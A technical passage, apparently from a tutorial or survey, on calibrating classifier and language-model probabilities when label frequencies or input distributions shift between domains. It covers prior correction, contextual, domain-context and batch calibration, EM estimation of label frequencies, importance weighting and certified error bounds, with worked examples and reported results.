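This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and the bracketed term as the intercept. In the example, the intercept is −2.20 − 0 = −2.20. The model's probability of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85, and adding the intercept gives −1.35, which is a probability of 0.21, as before. With more than two labels, each has its own intercept, ln(new prior) − ln(old prior).

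When a developer fits the intercept to labelled data, the fit chooses the new base rate. Estienne and colleagues show this by setting the derivative of the log loss to zero. With the slope fixed at 1, the loss is lowest when, for every label *k*:

average corrected probability of label *k* = share of the validation examples with label *k*

The same condition holds for ordinary Platt scaling, where the slope is also fitted. The corrected probabilities on the validation data therefore always average to the base rate of that data, and the intercept still reflects that rate when the developer uses the map elsewhere.

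Suppose the model favors neither label and the developer fits the intercept on a source domain where 30% of messages are urgent. The intercept is then −0.85, which turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.50. In a target domain where 10% are urgent, the same 0.70 should become 0.21. If the developer knows both rates, they can correct the intercept by subtracting the log-odds of the source rate and adding those of the target rate, which lowers it by 1.35.

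When a map corrects confidence scores, the two labels are "right" and "wrong", and the base rate is the model's accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time on the source and 50% on the target, an intercept fitted on the source is too high for the target by 1.39 in log-odds. A corrected confidence of 0.90 should then be 0.69, provided that the scores of right answers have the same distribution in both domains, and so do the scores of wrong answers.

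### Counting labels

The most direct way to estimate the true label frequencies is to count labels in a random sample of the target data. The sample has to be random because a developer who collects equal numbers of two labels will find 50% of each, whatever their true rates. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

Small samples give rough estimates. With 50 labels and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50), or about 4 percentage points, so estimates of 6% and 14% are both unsurprising. The first would turn the model's 0.70 into 0.13, and the second into 0.28.

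A rare label can be missing from a small sample. A label with a true frequency of 2%, for example, has a 36% chance of not appearing among 50 examples. If it doesn't appear, its estimated prior is zero, and the correction rules it out for every input. Adding a small number, such as one, to every label's count avoids this.

Estienne and colleagues tested priors estimated from label counts on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, using four text classification tasks. They estimated the model's own label prior from its average prediction, then replaced it with either the counted label frequencies or equal frequencies. On DBPedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, correcting with counts from fewer than 80 examples gave lower accuracy than no correction. Assuming equal frequencies worked better because the topics are almost equally common. On TREC, a set of questions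 sorted into six types that are not equally common, counts worked better than equal frequencies once there were enough examples.

Developers often know the label frequencies from past records, such as the share of last year's messages that were urgent. These records usually give a better estimate than a count from a few dozen labels, as long as the share is stable.

### Measuring the model's lean

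For an ordinary classifier, the old prior is roughly how common each label was in its training data. A general language model has no such training set for most tasks, so developers have to measure its bias toward each label from its outputs.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found three sources of this lean in GPT-3. The model favoured labels common among the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in ordinary text. On DBPedia, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common. Reordering the examples alone could change a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%.

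These biases are often a simple shift in the probabilities. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 assigned so much probability to "positive" that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy on the validation data.

#### Contextual calibration

The method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, contextual calibration, estimates the lean without any data from the task:

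1. Keep the prompt, including its examples, but replace the input with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability that the model gives each label.
3. Divide the label probabilities for every real input by these numbers, and choose the label with the highest result.

With one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it gives a real review 0.60 for positive and 0.40 for negative. Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 and rescaling gives 0.48 and 0.52, so the answer changes to negative. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three inputs without content, which were "N/A", a mask placeholder and no text.

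In 2021, they reported accuracy gains of up to 30 percentage points. With four examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on a set of news articles. One gain in their results was even larger, from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia with no examples. The method made little difference where the model was already accurate, such as on film reviews with eight examples, where accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

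Contextual calibration removes a model's bias toward certain labels by adjusting its probabilities so that an empty input gives every label the same probability. This is equivalent to setting the new prior to equal label frequencies. If 10% of messages are urgent, the developer still has to multiply the calibrated probability of "urgent" by 0.10 and that of "not urgent" by 0.90.

#### Domain-context calibration

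"N/A" may not be neutral, and a model's bias toward a label can also depend on the kind of text it is given. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a set of tweets that the model had to label as hateful or neutral. Given random English words, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, favored neither label. Given random words from the tweets, it put 95% on "hate", although the two labels were about equally common in the data.

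Domain-context calibration measures a model's bias toward particular labels using random words from unlabelled texts. The developer pools the words from these texts and randomly draws as many as an average text contains, and the model assigns label probabilities to them. The developer does this 20 times and averages the probabilities. As in contextual calibration, the developer then divides the label probabilities for real inputs by these averages.

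The gains were largest on tasks where in-domain words shifted the model's preference most. The table shows results on three such sets of tweets, labelled for hate, irony and offensive language, with eight examples in the prompt. Scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages over the labels. Text-davinci-002 was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

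| Model | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| Text-davinci-002 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Instruction tuning raised the uncorrected score, but the tuned model still gained about as much from the correction as the original did.

#### Batch calibration

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) measures the model's bias toward each label on real inputs rather than artificial ones such as random words. The method averages each label's score over a batch of unlabelled inputs, then subtracts that average from the label's score on every input. When the scores are log-probabilities, subtracting is equivalent to dividing the probabilities, as the other two methods do.

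The method needs no extra calls to the model because it reuses predictions that the developer wants anyway. It can also run on a stream of inputs. After *n* batches, the developer updates the estimate by weighting the old average by *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) and the new batch by 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good results.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues compared the three methods on PaLM 2, a family of models Google released in 2023. They used 13 classification tasks, with one example of each label in the prompt. Many of the tasks involve judging a pair of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

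| Average accuracy | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration did best on average for both models. But the average prediction also depends on the batch's true label frequencies, so the method can treat a label that is rare in the batch as one the model underpredicts.

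A developer with some labelled data can adjust the strength of the correction. Zhou, Wan and colleagues multiplied the subtracted average by a number γ, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction, and chose the γ with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples. Tuning γ this way raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%, so most of the correction's total gain did not require labels.

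#### Better answers or better probabilities?

These results measure whether the model picks the right label, so they don't show that its probabilities became calibrated. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that their goal differs from statistical calibration, the sense used for confidence scores. With two labels, removing a lean toward one of them multiplies the odds by the same factor for every input. This can correct a model that favours one label, but not one that is overconfident whichever label it picks.

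Estienne and colleagues measured log loss as well as accuracy. Without correction, GPT-2 XL's log loss was usually close to or worse than that of a system that ignores the input and always returns the label frequencies. Dividing by the average prediction over 600 unlabelled examples improved both log loss and accuracy, and did better than contextual calibration. Fitting a slope together with the intercepts, which takes 600 labelled examples, did better still, especially on log loss. This suggests that part of the error was in the model's confidence, which changing the prior can't correct.

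### Estimating label frequencies without labels

Sometimes the developer has labelled data from the source domain but only unlabelled inputs from the target. Under label shift, two families of methods can then estimate the target's label frequencies from the model's outputs alone.

#### Confusion-matrix methods

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier gives each answer for each true label. Suppose that, on the source data, the model answers "urgent" for 80% of urgent messages and 20% of routine ones. On the target, it answers "urgent" for 26% of messages. If π is the target's true rate of urgent messages, then:

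0.26 = 0.80 × π + 0.20 × (1 − π)

The solution is π = 0.10. With more labels, there is one such equation per label, and solving them together means inverting the matrix.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows that this works even when a classifier is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix has an inverse. A model that answered "urgent" equally often for both kinds of message would fail this condition, because its answers would contain no information about the rate. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes a hard version, which counts the model's top answers, from a soft version, which uses its probabilities.

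Sampling noise can produce impossible estimates. If the model happened to answer "urgent" for only 18% of the target messages, the estimate would be −3%. The usual remedy is to replace negative values with zero. A later variant instead adds a penalty that keeps the estimated frequencies closer to those of the source.

#### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between filling in missing information and updating an estimate. Here the missing information is the labels:

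1. Start with the source's label frequencies as the guess for the target.
2. Apply the Bayes correction to every target input, with the current guess as the new prior.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the model from the last example gives "urgent" a probability of either 0.80 or 0.20 and is calibrated on a source where half the messages are urgent. On the target, 26% of messages get 0.80 and the rest get 0.20. The estimated urgent rate starts at 50%, falls to 36%, 27%, 22% and 18%, and eventually settles at 10%, which matches the confusion matrix estimate. The final correction changes 0.80 to 0.31 and 0.20 to 0.03.

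The model's raw average on the target is 36%, between the true rate of 10% and the model's built-in prior of 50%. If a developer knows the true rate but uses the raw average as the old prior, replacing 36% with 10% in a single step turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.45, and the corrected probabilities average 15% instead of 10%. Estienne and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts the intercepts repeatedly until the corrected average matches the desired frequencies, which would give the right value of 0.31 here. In their experiments, the single step worked about as well.

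Saerens and colleagues tested EM and the confusion matrix with a small neural network. They trained it on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different class frequencies. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| True rate of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true rate known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
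| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Both methods underestimated how far the rate had moved from 50%, but EM came closer. Correcting the predictions with EM's estimate gave an accuracy within half a percentage point of what the true rate would have given, so a rough estimate was good enough for choosing labels.

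They also proposed a test of whether the frequencies have changed, which compares how well the old and the estimated frequencies fit the new inputs. At the 1% significance level, it detected the change in all ten runs at every shifted rate and raised no false alarms at the unchanged rate of 50%. A developer can use the test to decide whether a correction is worth making.

#### Calibrating before EM

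EM treats the model's probabilities as correct, so it works poorly if they are badly calibrated on the source. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) therefore calibrate first, fitting a single temperature and one intercept per label on labelled source data. With two labels, this is the same as Platt scaling. They then run EM on the unlabelled target inputs and apply the Bayes correction with the estimated frequencies. This replaces the source's base rate in the fitted intercepts with an estimate of the target's.

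Temperature scaling alone was not enough, because a label's average predicted probability could still differ from its frequency. For the same reason, Alexandari and colleagues use the model's average calibrated prediction on the source as the old prior, rather than the label counts. They prove that only this choice makes EM return the original prior when the target does not differ from the source and there is plenty of data. With label counts, leftover calibration error would appear as a change in label frequencies.

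In their experiments on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans, EM after calibration did better than the confusion-matrix methods. They also proved that the quantity EM maximises has no lower peaks where the procedure could get stuck, a risk Saerens and colleagues had warned about.

### Priors that vary with the prompt

The methods above for measuring a model's lean usually estimate one prior and apply it to every input. But many systems now search for prompt examples similar to each input, and each set of examples can create a different lean. Measuring the lean for every prompt adds a lot of computation. Contextual calibration with three empty inputs, for example, takes three extra model calls per input.

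In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) predict the lean from the surprise of each example's label in the prompt. Surprise is the log loss on the true label, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels just before it reaches the true one. It is high when the model gave the true label a low probability. On four two-label tasks, adding an example shifted the lean further towards that example's label when the label was more surprising.

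Surprise calibration turns each example into a list of numbers, one per label, that record how surprising the example was and which way it should move the prior. A small recurrent network processes these lists in order and outputs a shift for each label's log-probability. The developer trains the network on labelled inputs by minimising log loss. After that, each new input needs only one call to the language model.

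Tan and colleagues tested this on eight classification tasks. Each prompt included three examples chosen for their word overlap with the input. The table shows average accuracy for two models that Alibaba released in 2024.

| Correction | Needs labels? | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual, new prior for each prompt | No | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Batch, one prior for all prompts | No | 76.5% | 78.8% |
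| Batch, new prior for each prompt | No | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| Linear probe, one prior for all prompts | Yes | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Surprise | Yes | 78.7% | 81.0% |

Surprise calibration had the highest average for both models. But this is weaker evidence that priors should vary with the prompt, because a separate batch estimate for each prompt did no better than a single one. The fairest comparison is with the linear probe, which also learns from labels but uses one prior. Surprise calibration beat it by 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger. The network's training labels also affect the shifts it learns, so it can carry the base rate of its training data to a new domain, as a fitted intercept can.

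Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, estimate the label prior with EM and add adjustable pseudo-counts to the label totals in each round, much like adding one to every count in a small sample. This makes the estimates more stable when some labels are rare. An online version updates the prior after every input without storing earlier inputs.

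*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) first counts the predicted labels of the inputs on which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, correcting each one's probabilities with the label frequencies counted so far and adding its most likely label to the count. Only the top label has to be right, so the method depends less on exact probabilities than EM does, and it gave more accurate frequencies than EM on two sets of images. Both this method and Hu and Barria's were tested only on images, so it is unclear how well either works with a language model's probabilities.

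## What must two domains share for a correction to carry over?

A calibration map replaces each confidence with an estimate of how often answers at that confidence were right on the source domain. If a model got 75% of its 0.90-confidence answers right on the source, the map lowers 0.90 to 0.75. This correction is also right for the target domain if the model gets 75% of its 0.90-confidence answers right there. The domains can differ in other ways; for example, the target may be harder overall, as long as the model has low confidence in more of its answers.

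Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that if predictions made at each confidence level are correct equally often in several domains, a single map that captures this relationship exactly will calibrate the predictions in all of them, without worsening the Brier score in any. They also describe a classifier that gives some patients a 0.90 probability of being ill. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, no single map is right for both, because it can turn 0.90 into only one number.

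### Three kinds of shift

A given confidence can be right more or less often on the target for three reasons.

| Kind of shift | What stays the same | What changes | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The chance of each label for a given input | The mix of inputs | Refit the map on reweighted source examples |
| Label shift | The inputs that go with each label | How common each label is | Replace the old label frequencies with the new ones |
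| Conditional shift | Possibly the mix of inputs and the label frequencies | The chance of each label for a given input | Fit a new map on labelled target examples |

Covariate shift matters because a model can give the same confidence to different kinds of inputs. Suppose a model has 0.80 confidence in its answers to trivia questions about both famous and obscure people, but gets 90% of the questions about famous people right and 60% of those about obscure people. On a source with equal numbers of each, 75% of the answers are right, so the map turns 0.80 into 0.75. If 90% of the target questions are about obscure people, only 63% of the answers are right. The model's accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed, so a developer can repair the map by giving more weight to the source questions about obscure people.

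Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, found a larger effect in an artificial two-class problem they built. After they fitted isotonic regression on the source, 70–80% of the source cases with probabilities of 0.7 to 0.8 were positive, as good calibration requires. On the target, nearly all the cases in that range were positive, and the source-fitted map did worse than no correction.

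The Bayes correction adjusts for label shift. For example, a developer might fit a customer-message classifier on equal numbers of urgent and routine messages, then use it where 10% are urgent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar case in which a language model judges whether answers are correct. Researchers may collect one set of answers to study the judge's errors and another to reflect realistic use, so the share of correct answers differs. The paper assumes that the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same across the two sets, because the judge and its prompt are the same.

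Under conditional shift, the same input has different label probabilities in the two domains, as can happen when two groups of annotators use a label differently. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) compared classifiers trained on three collections of texts labelled for emotions. On the same 2,765 social media posts, a classifier trained on similar posts marked 71% as fearful, while one trained on Reddit comments marked 8%. The two classifiers still ranked the posts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so an increasing map could fix most of the difference.

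"Surprise" was harder to fix. Scores from a classifier trained on film subtitles and one trained on social media posts had a rank correlation of only 0.33. The first classifier placed a text about someone with a black eye who is happy to have won near the 77th percentile for surprise, while the second placed it near the 5th.

Öhman and Koufakou also compared the subtitle classifier's Brier scores on social media texts with those of a classifier trained on such texts. The subtitle classifier's score was worse by 0.404 for fear and 0.166 for surprise. Isotonic regression fitted on labelled target texts reduced the gap to 0.039 for fear, but only to 0.073 for surprise. Isotonic regression fits an increasing map, which cannot make two different rankings agree, so closing the rest of the gap would require a different score.

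### Importance weighting

Importance weighting repairs covariate shift by making the labelled source examples count in proportion to how common such inputs are on the target. Let ℓ be the loss on one answer, such as its squared error or log loss, and let *g*(*s*) be the corrected confidence. The average loss on the target is:

Σ p_target(*x*) × p_target(*y* | *x*) × ℓ(*g*(*s*), *y*)

The sum runs over all inputs *x* and labels *y*. Under covariate shift, p_target(*y* | *x*) equals p_source(*y* | *x*). Making this substitution, then multiplying and dividing by p_source(*x*), gives:

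Σ p_source(*x*) × p_source(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*x*) × ℓ(*g*(*s*), *y*), where *w*(*x*) = p_target(*x*) ÷ p_source(*x*)

This is the average weighted loss on the source. A developer can therefore find the map with the lowest target loss by minimising the weighted source loss, without target labels. In the trivia example, famous people have a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and obscure people have a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted accuracy at 0.80 confidence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.60 = 0.63, which equals the accuracy on the target.

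The derivation requires that the probability of each label given the input be the same in both domains, and that every kind of input in the target domain also occur in the source. If the target has questions about obscure people and the source has none, computing the weight for those questions would require dividing by zero, and the source would have no examples to apply it to. Afrin and Shihab (2026) also note in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the score has to be a fixed function of the input, including any random seed.

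#### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know how common each input is, so they usually train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input a probability *c* of coming from the target, the input's estimated weight is *c* ÷ (1 − *c*). An input with *c* = 0.9 gets a weight of 9, and one with *c* = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.11.

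Large weights make the fit depend on few examples. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*², estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision. If 10 of 100 source questions are about obscure people, but 90% of target questions are, those 10 each get a weight of 9 and the others get 0.11, so the effective sample size is about 12. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a compromise that raises the weights to a power, which limits the largest ones but leaves some of the shift uncorrected. The best power depends on things the developer usually doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated weights are.

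Researchers have tried to make the domains easier to compare before estimating weights. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), an early extension of temperature scaling to covariate shift, learns features that are as similar as possible across the two domains. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues argue that estimating weights from raw text is infeasible because prompts can differ in so many ways, so they first convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.

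Lin and colleagues used the weights to choose prediction sets, lists of options meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They tested 272 ordered pairs of MMLU subjects, one as the source and the other as the target. Weighting raised the median share of sets containing the right answer for all 16 models, but it also made the sets somewhat larger. This is encouraging for weights based on meaning, but Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the weights improve corrections to single confidence scores.

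A source can have a high effective sample size without covering the target. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used weights to estimate the quality of new language-model systems from an old system's logged responses. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the responses to over 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time. For the systems that differed meaningfully from the old one, the region containing 90% of their own responses held only 19% to 49% of the logged ones, and adjusting the weights couldn't supply the missing responses.

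### A lower bound on the error

With some target labels, a developer can check a transferred map without knowing which kind of shift has occurred. Afrin and Shihab use a simple lower bound for this:

calibration error on the target ≥ |target accuracy − mean corrected confidence on the target|

Let *Q* be the corrected confidence of an answer, and *r*(*Q*) the true share of target answers at that confidence that are right. The calibration error is the average of |*r*(*Q*) − *Q*|, which is what ECE estimates with bins. The proof has three steps:

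1. The average of *r*(*Q*) over all target answers is the target accuracy.
2. The average of *r*(*Q*) − *Q* is therefore the target accuracy minus the mean corrected confidence.
3. The average of a set of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of their average, so the average of |*r*(*Q*) − *Q*| is at least the difference in step 2, ignoring its sign.

For example, if the mean corrected confidence is 0.80 and the model is right 55% of the time, the calibration error is at least 0.25. The error equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy when the corrected confidence is too high at every level or too low at every level. It is larger when the confidence is too high at some levels and too low at others, because those errors partly cancel in the average.

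The bound also explains when a difference in accuracy between the domains is a warning sign. Adding and subtracting the source values gives:

calibration error on the target ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in mean corrected confidence| − |source accuracy − mean corrected confidence on the source|

Platt scaling makes the last term zero on the data used to fit it. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% on the source to 55% on the target. If the mean corrected confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the error is at least 0.20. If the mean confidence falls to 0.55 instead, the bound is zero, because confidence has fallen as much as accuracy.

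#### The same accuracy gap with different errors

A correction can fail even when the bound is zero. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a model that gives half its answers a confidence of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. The model is calibrated on the source domain, so the fitted map leaves its scores unchanged. The developer then uses the model on two target domains.

| | Source | Target A | Target B |
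|---|---|---|---|
| Share right at 0.25 confidence | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Share right at 0.75 confidence | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The accuracy gap between source and target is zero in both cases, but the map is perfect on target A and wrong by 0.50 on every answer in target B. The lower bound is also zero for both, because the errors on target B cancel. Both targets have the same distribution of scores as the source, so a developer can't detect the problem from the scores alone. The AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25 on target B, but measuring this requires target labels.

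### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab's second counterexample shows that no method can guarantee good calibration on the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data alone. Suppose all target inputs are identical and so get the same score. The model could be right 25% of the time in one such target and 75% in another. The method receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same confidence *q*, which can't match both accuracies.

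Its calibration error is |*q* − 0.25| in the first case and |*q* − 0.75| in the second. These errors add up to at least 0.50, so at least one must be 0.25 or more. Choosing *q* = 0.50 minimizes the larger error, making both exactly 0.25. More unlabelled examples don't help, because they would all be copies of the same input.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for prediction sets in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. Without an assumption linking the two domains, a developer can't determine how labels are distributed among the target inputs, even with unlimited unlabeled inputs. Assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift make guarantees possible by ruling out most of the possible targets.

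The developer still has to choose the right assumption, and unlabelled data may fit more than one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves this with an example in which the same data are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift, but the two assumptions imply different error rates for a classifier.

The earlier example of expectation-maximisation has the same problem. The model gave 26% of the target messages a 0.80 probability of being urgent and the rest 0.20. If the change is label shift, 10% of the messages are urgent, and 0.80 should become 0.31. If instead the mix of messages changed but the chance that each one is urgent stayed the same, 36% are urgent, and 0.80 is still correct.

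A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell label shift from covariate shift, however many unlabelled messages they collect. Labelling a random sample of 50 messages would usually be enough, because about 5 would be urgent under label shift and about 18 under covariate shift.

### Tests with a known shift

It is hard to know why a correction failed on a real domain, because several kinds of shift can occur together. Afrin and Shihab therefore built artificial domains in which they controlled the shift. They started with records from 12 open-weight language models acting as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then gave a number from 0 to 1 for how correct that model's answer was.

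For most tests, they used isotonic regression to estimate how often each judge's scores were right, then generated new outcomes from these estimates. They fitted Platt scaling on 200 source examples, tested it on 2,000 target examples, and repeated this 30 times for each judge. The table shows average Brier scores on the target. The repair is a prior correction for label shift and importance weighting in every other row.

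| Shift | Platt scaling, no repair | Repair estimated from the data | Repair with the true weights or label frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, designed so that weighting matters | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first test, answers with scores below the median were right 75% of the time, and those above it 25%. Afrin and Shihab didn't allow negative slopes in Platt scaling, so it couldn't fit this falling pattern. The source had mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones, so an unweighted fit learned mostly from scores that were rare in the target. Weighting removed most of the added error, and the estimated weights worked as well as the true ones. But the weighted fit's error of 0.256 was still slightly worse than the 0.25 from assigning every answer a confidence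 of 0.5. A map that could follow the falling pattern would have an error of about 0.19.

Weighting made no real difference in the mild test because the shift changed how common each score was, but not how often predictions with a given score were correct. This is the condition that Wald and colleagues identified. When it holds, an unweighted map that fits the relationship between score and accuracy well on the source also works on the target.

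In a test of label shift, Afrin and Shihab lowered the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points. Estimating the new share by expectation-maximisation, which needs no target labels, achieved about a third of the improvement possible with the true share. On real data the method can fail even when label frequencies matter a lot. Öhman and Koufakou studied 30 transfers between emotion datasets, in which classifiers trained on one dataset were applied to another. Their Brier scores were on average 0.112 worse than those of classifiers trained on the target dataset. Correcting with the label frequencies in each dataset's training data halved this gap to 0.055, but estimating the frequencies by expectation-maximisation raised it to 0.122.

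To create conditional shift, Afrin and Shihab kept the scores the same but reversed how often they were right, so a score that had been right 80% of the time was now right 20% of the time. Weighting can't help because the inputs haven't changed and the true weights are all 1, so detecting the reversal requires labels from the target domain.

### A certificate of failure

Afrin and Shihab turned the lower bound into a test that can certify that a transferred map has failed. The developer estimates the accuracies and mean corrected confidences from labelled samples of both domains, then subtracts a margin for sampling error:

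L = |change in accuracy| − |change in mean corrected confidence| − |source accuracy − mean corrected confidence on the source| − 4ε_source − 2ε_target

If L is above the largest calibration error the developer will accept, the test rejects the map. If L is lower, the map may still be bad, as target B shows. Each ε limits how far an estimate from *n* labelled examples is likely to be from the true value:

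ε = √( ln(4(*K* + 1) ÷ δ) ÷ 2*n* )

*K* is the number of maps under test, and δ is the chance that any of the bounds is wrong. The source terms count four times because the source accuracy and the mean source confidence each appear twice in the formula. With six maps and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.44 for 16 labels. If both samples had 16 labels, the total margin would be 2.67. Accuracy can't change by more than 1, so the test could never reject anything.

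Afrin and Shihab measured how many bad maps the test caught in artificial populations based on the judges' records. They counted a map as bad if its true calibration error was above 0.10, and nearly all the maps were bad by that definition.

| Labels in each domain | Total margin | Bad maps detected |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.89 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 512 | 0.47 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 12.8% |

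The lower bounds were correct in every trial, but the test failed to reject most of the bad maps even with 1,024 labels in each domain. With that many labels, the test rejects a map only if the change in accuracy exceeds the other two differences by more than 0.43. The margin is large partly because the formula for ε holds for any distribution of scores and covers all six maps at once. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. Afrin and Shihab found that a small set of target labels was more useful for fitting a new correction than for this test.

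Much of the weakness comes from comparing the target with the source. The original bound is never weaker than the comparison and needs no source labels. It uses only the accuracy and mean corrected confidence on the target, so its margin is 2ε_target, or 0.11 with 1,024 labels. A developer who accepts an ordinary 95% confidence interval can use fewer target labels. For example, if the differences between outcome and confidence have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 labels are enough to estimate their average to within about 0.10.

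Landesberg and Narayan use this kind of direct test. They calibrated a language-model judge's scores on one system's responses, using GPT-5's ratings as the labels. They then checked the average difference between the label and the calibrated score for four other systems answering the same kinds of prompts. The calibration passed for three. For the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, the calibrated scores were too high by an average of 0.31.

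Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the difference within each tenth of the scores when more precision matters. On target B, checking each confidence separately would show that 0.25 is 0.50 too low and 0.75 is 0.50 too high.

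## When does a wrong label prior do harm?

With two labels, correcting for a label prior adds the same number to the log-odds of every input:

shift = logit(assumed frequency) − logit(estimated lean)

The right shift uses the true values of both. As a rule of thumb, a correction does harm if it moves the log-odds in the wrong direction or more than twice as far as it should, because either leaves a larger error than before.

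The prior therefore needs to be much more accurate when the model's original error is small. Suppose 10% of messages are urgent, but the model favours "urgent" as if the rate were 50%. If the developer knows the model's implicit rate, correcting with any assumed rate between about 1% and 50% is better than making no correction. If the implicit rate is instead 12%, only assumed rates between about 8% and 12% are better.

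### Unequal labels

Contextual calibration explicitly treats all labels as equally common. Dividing by the model's average prediction on unlabelled data can have a similar effect, because it can raise the probability of a rare label as if the model had underpredicted it.

KPT is a classifier that has a language model fill in a missing word and maps the word to a label. It divides each word's probability by that word's average probability over a sample of unlabelled texts. This penalises any label the model predicts often, which pushes the predictions towards equal shares for each label. *Beyond Prompting* (Fei, Meng and colleagues, 2022) argues that this step improved KPT's results only because the test datasets happened to be balanced. Batch calibration has the same form, so the objection should apply to it too.

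If 50 of 1,000 messages (5%) are urgent and a model's probabilities are already calibrated, its average probability for "urgent" is 0.05. Dividing the model's probabilities by 0.05 for "urgent" and 0.95 for "routine" damages this calibration by multiplying the odds of "urgent" by 19.

| Messages | Urgent ones among them | Model's probability of "urgent" | After the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
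| 160 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

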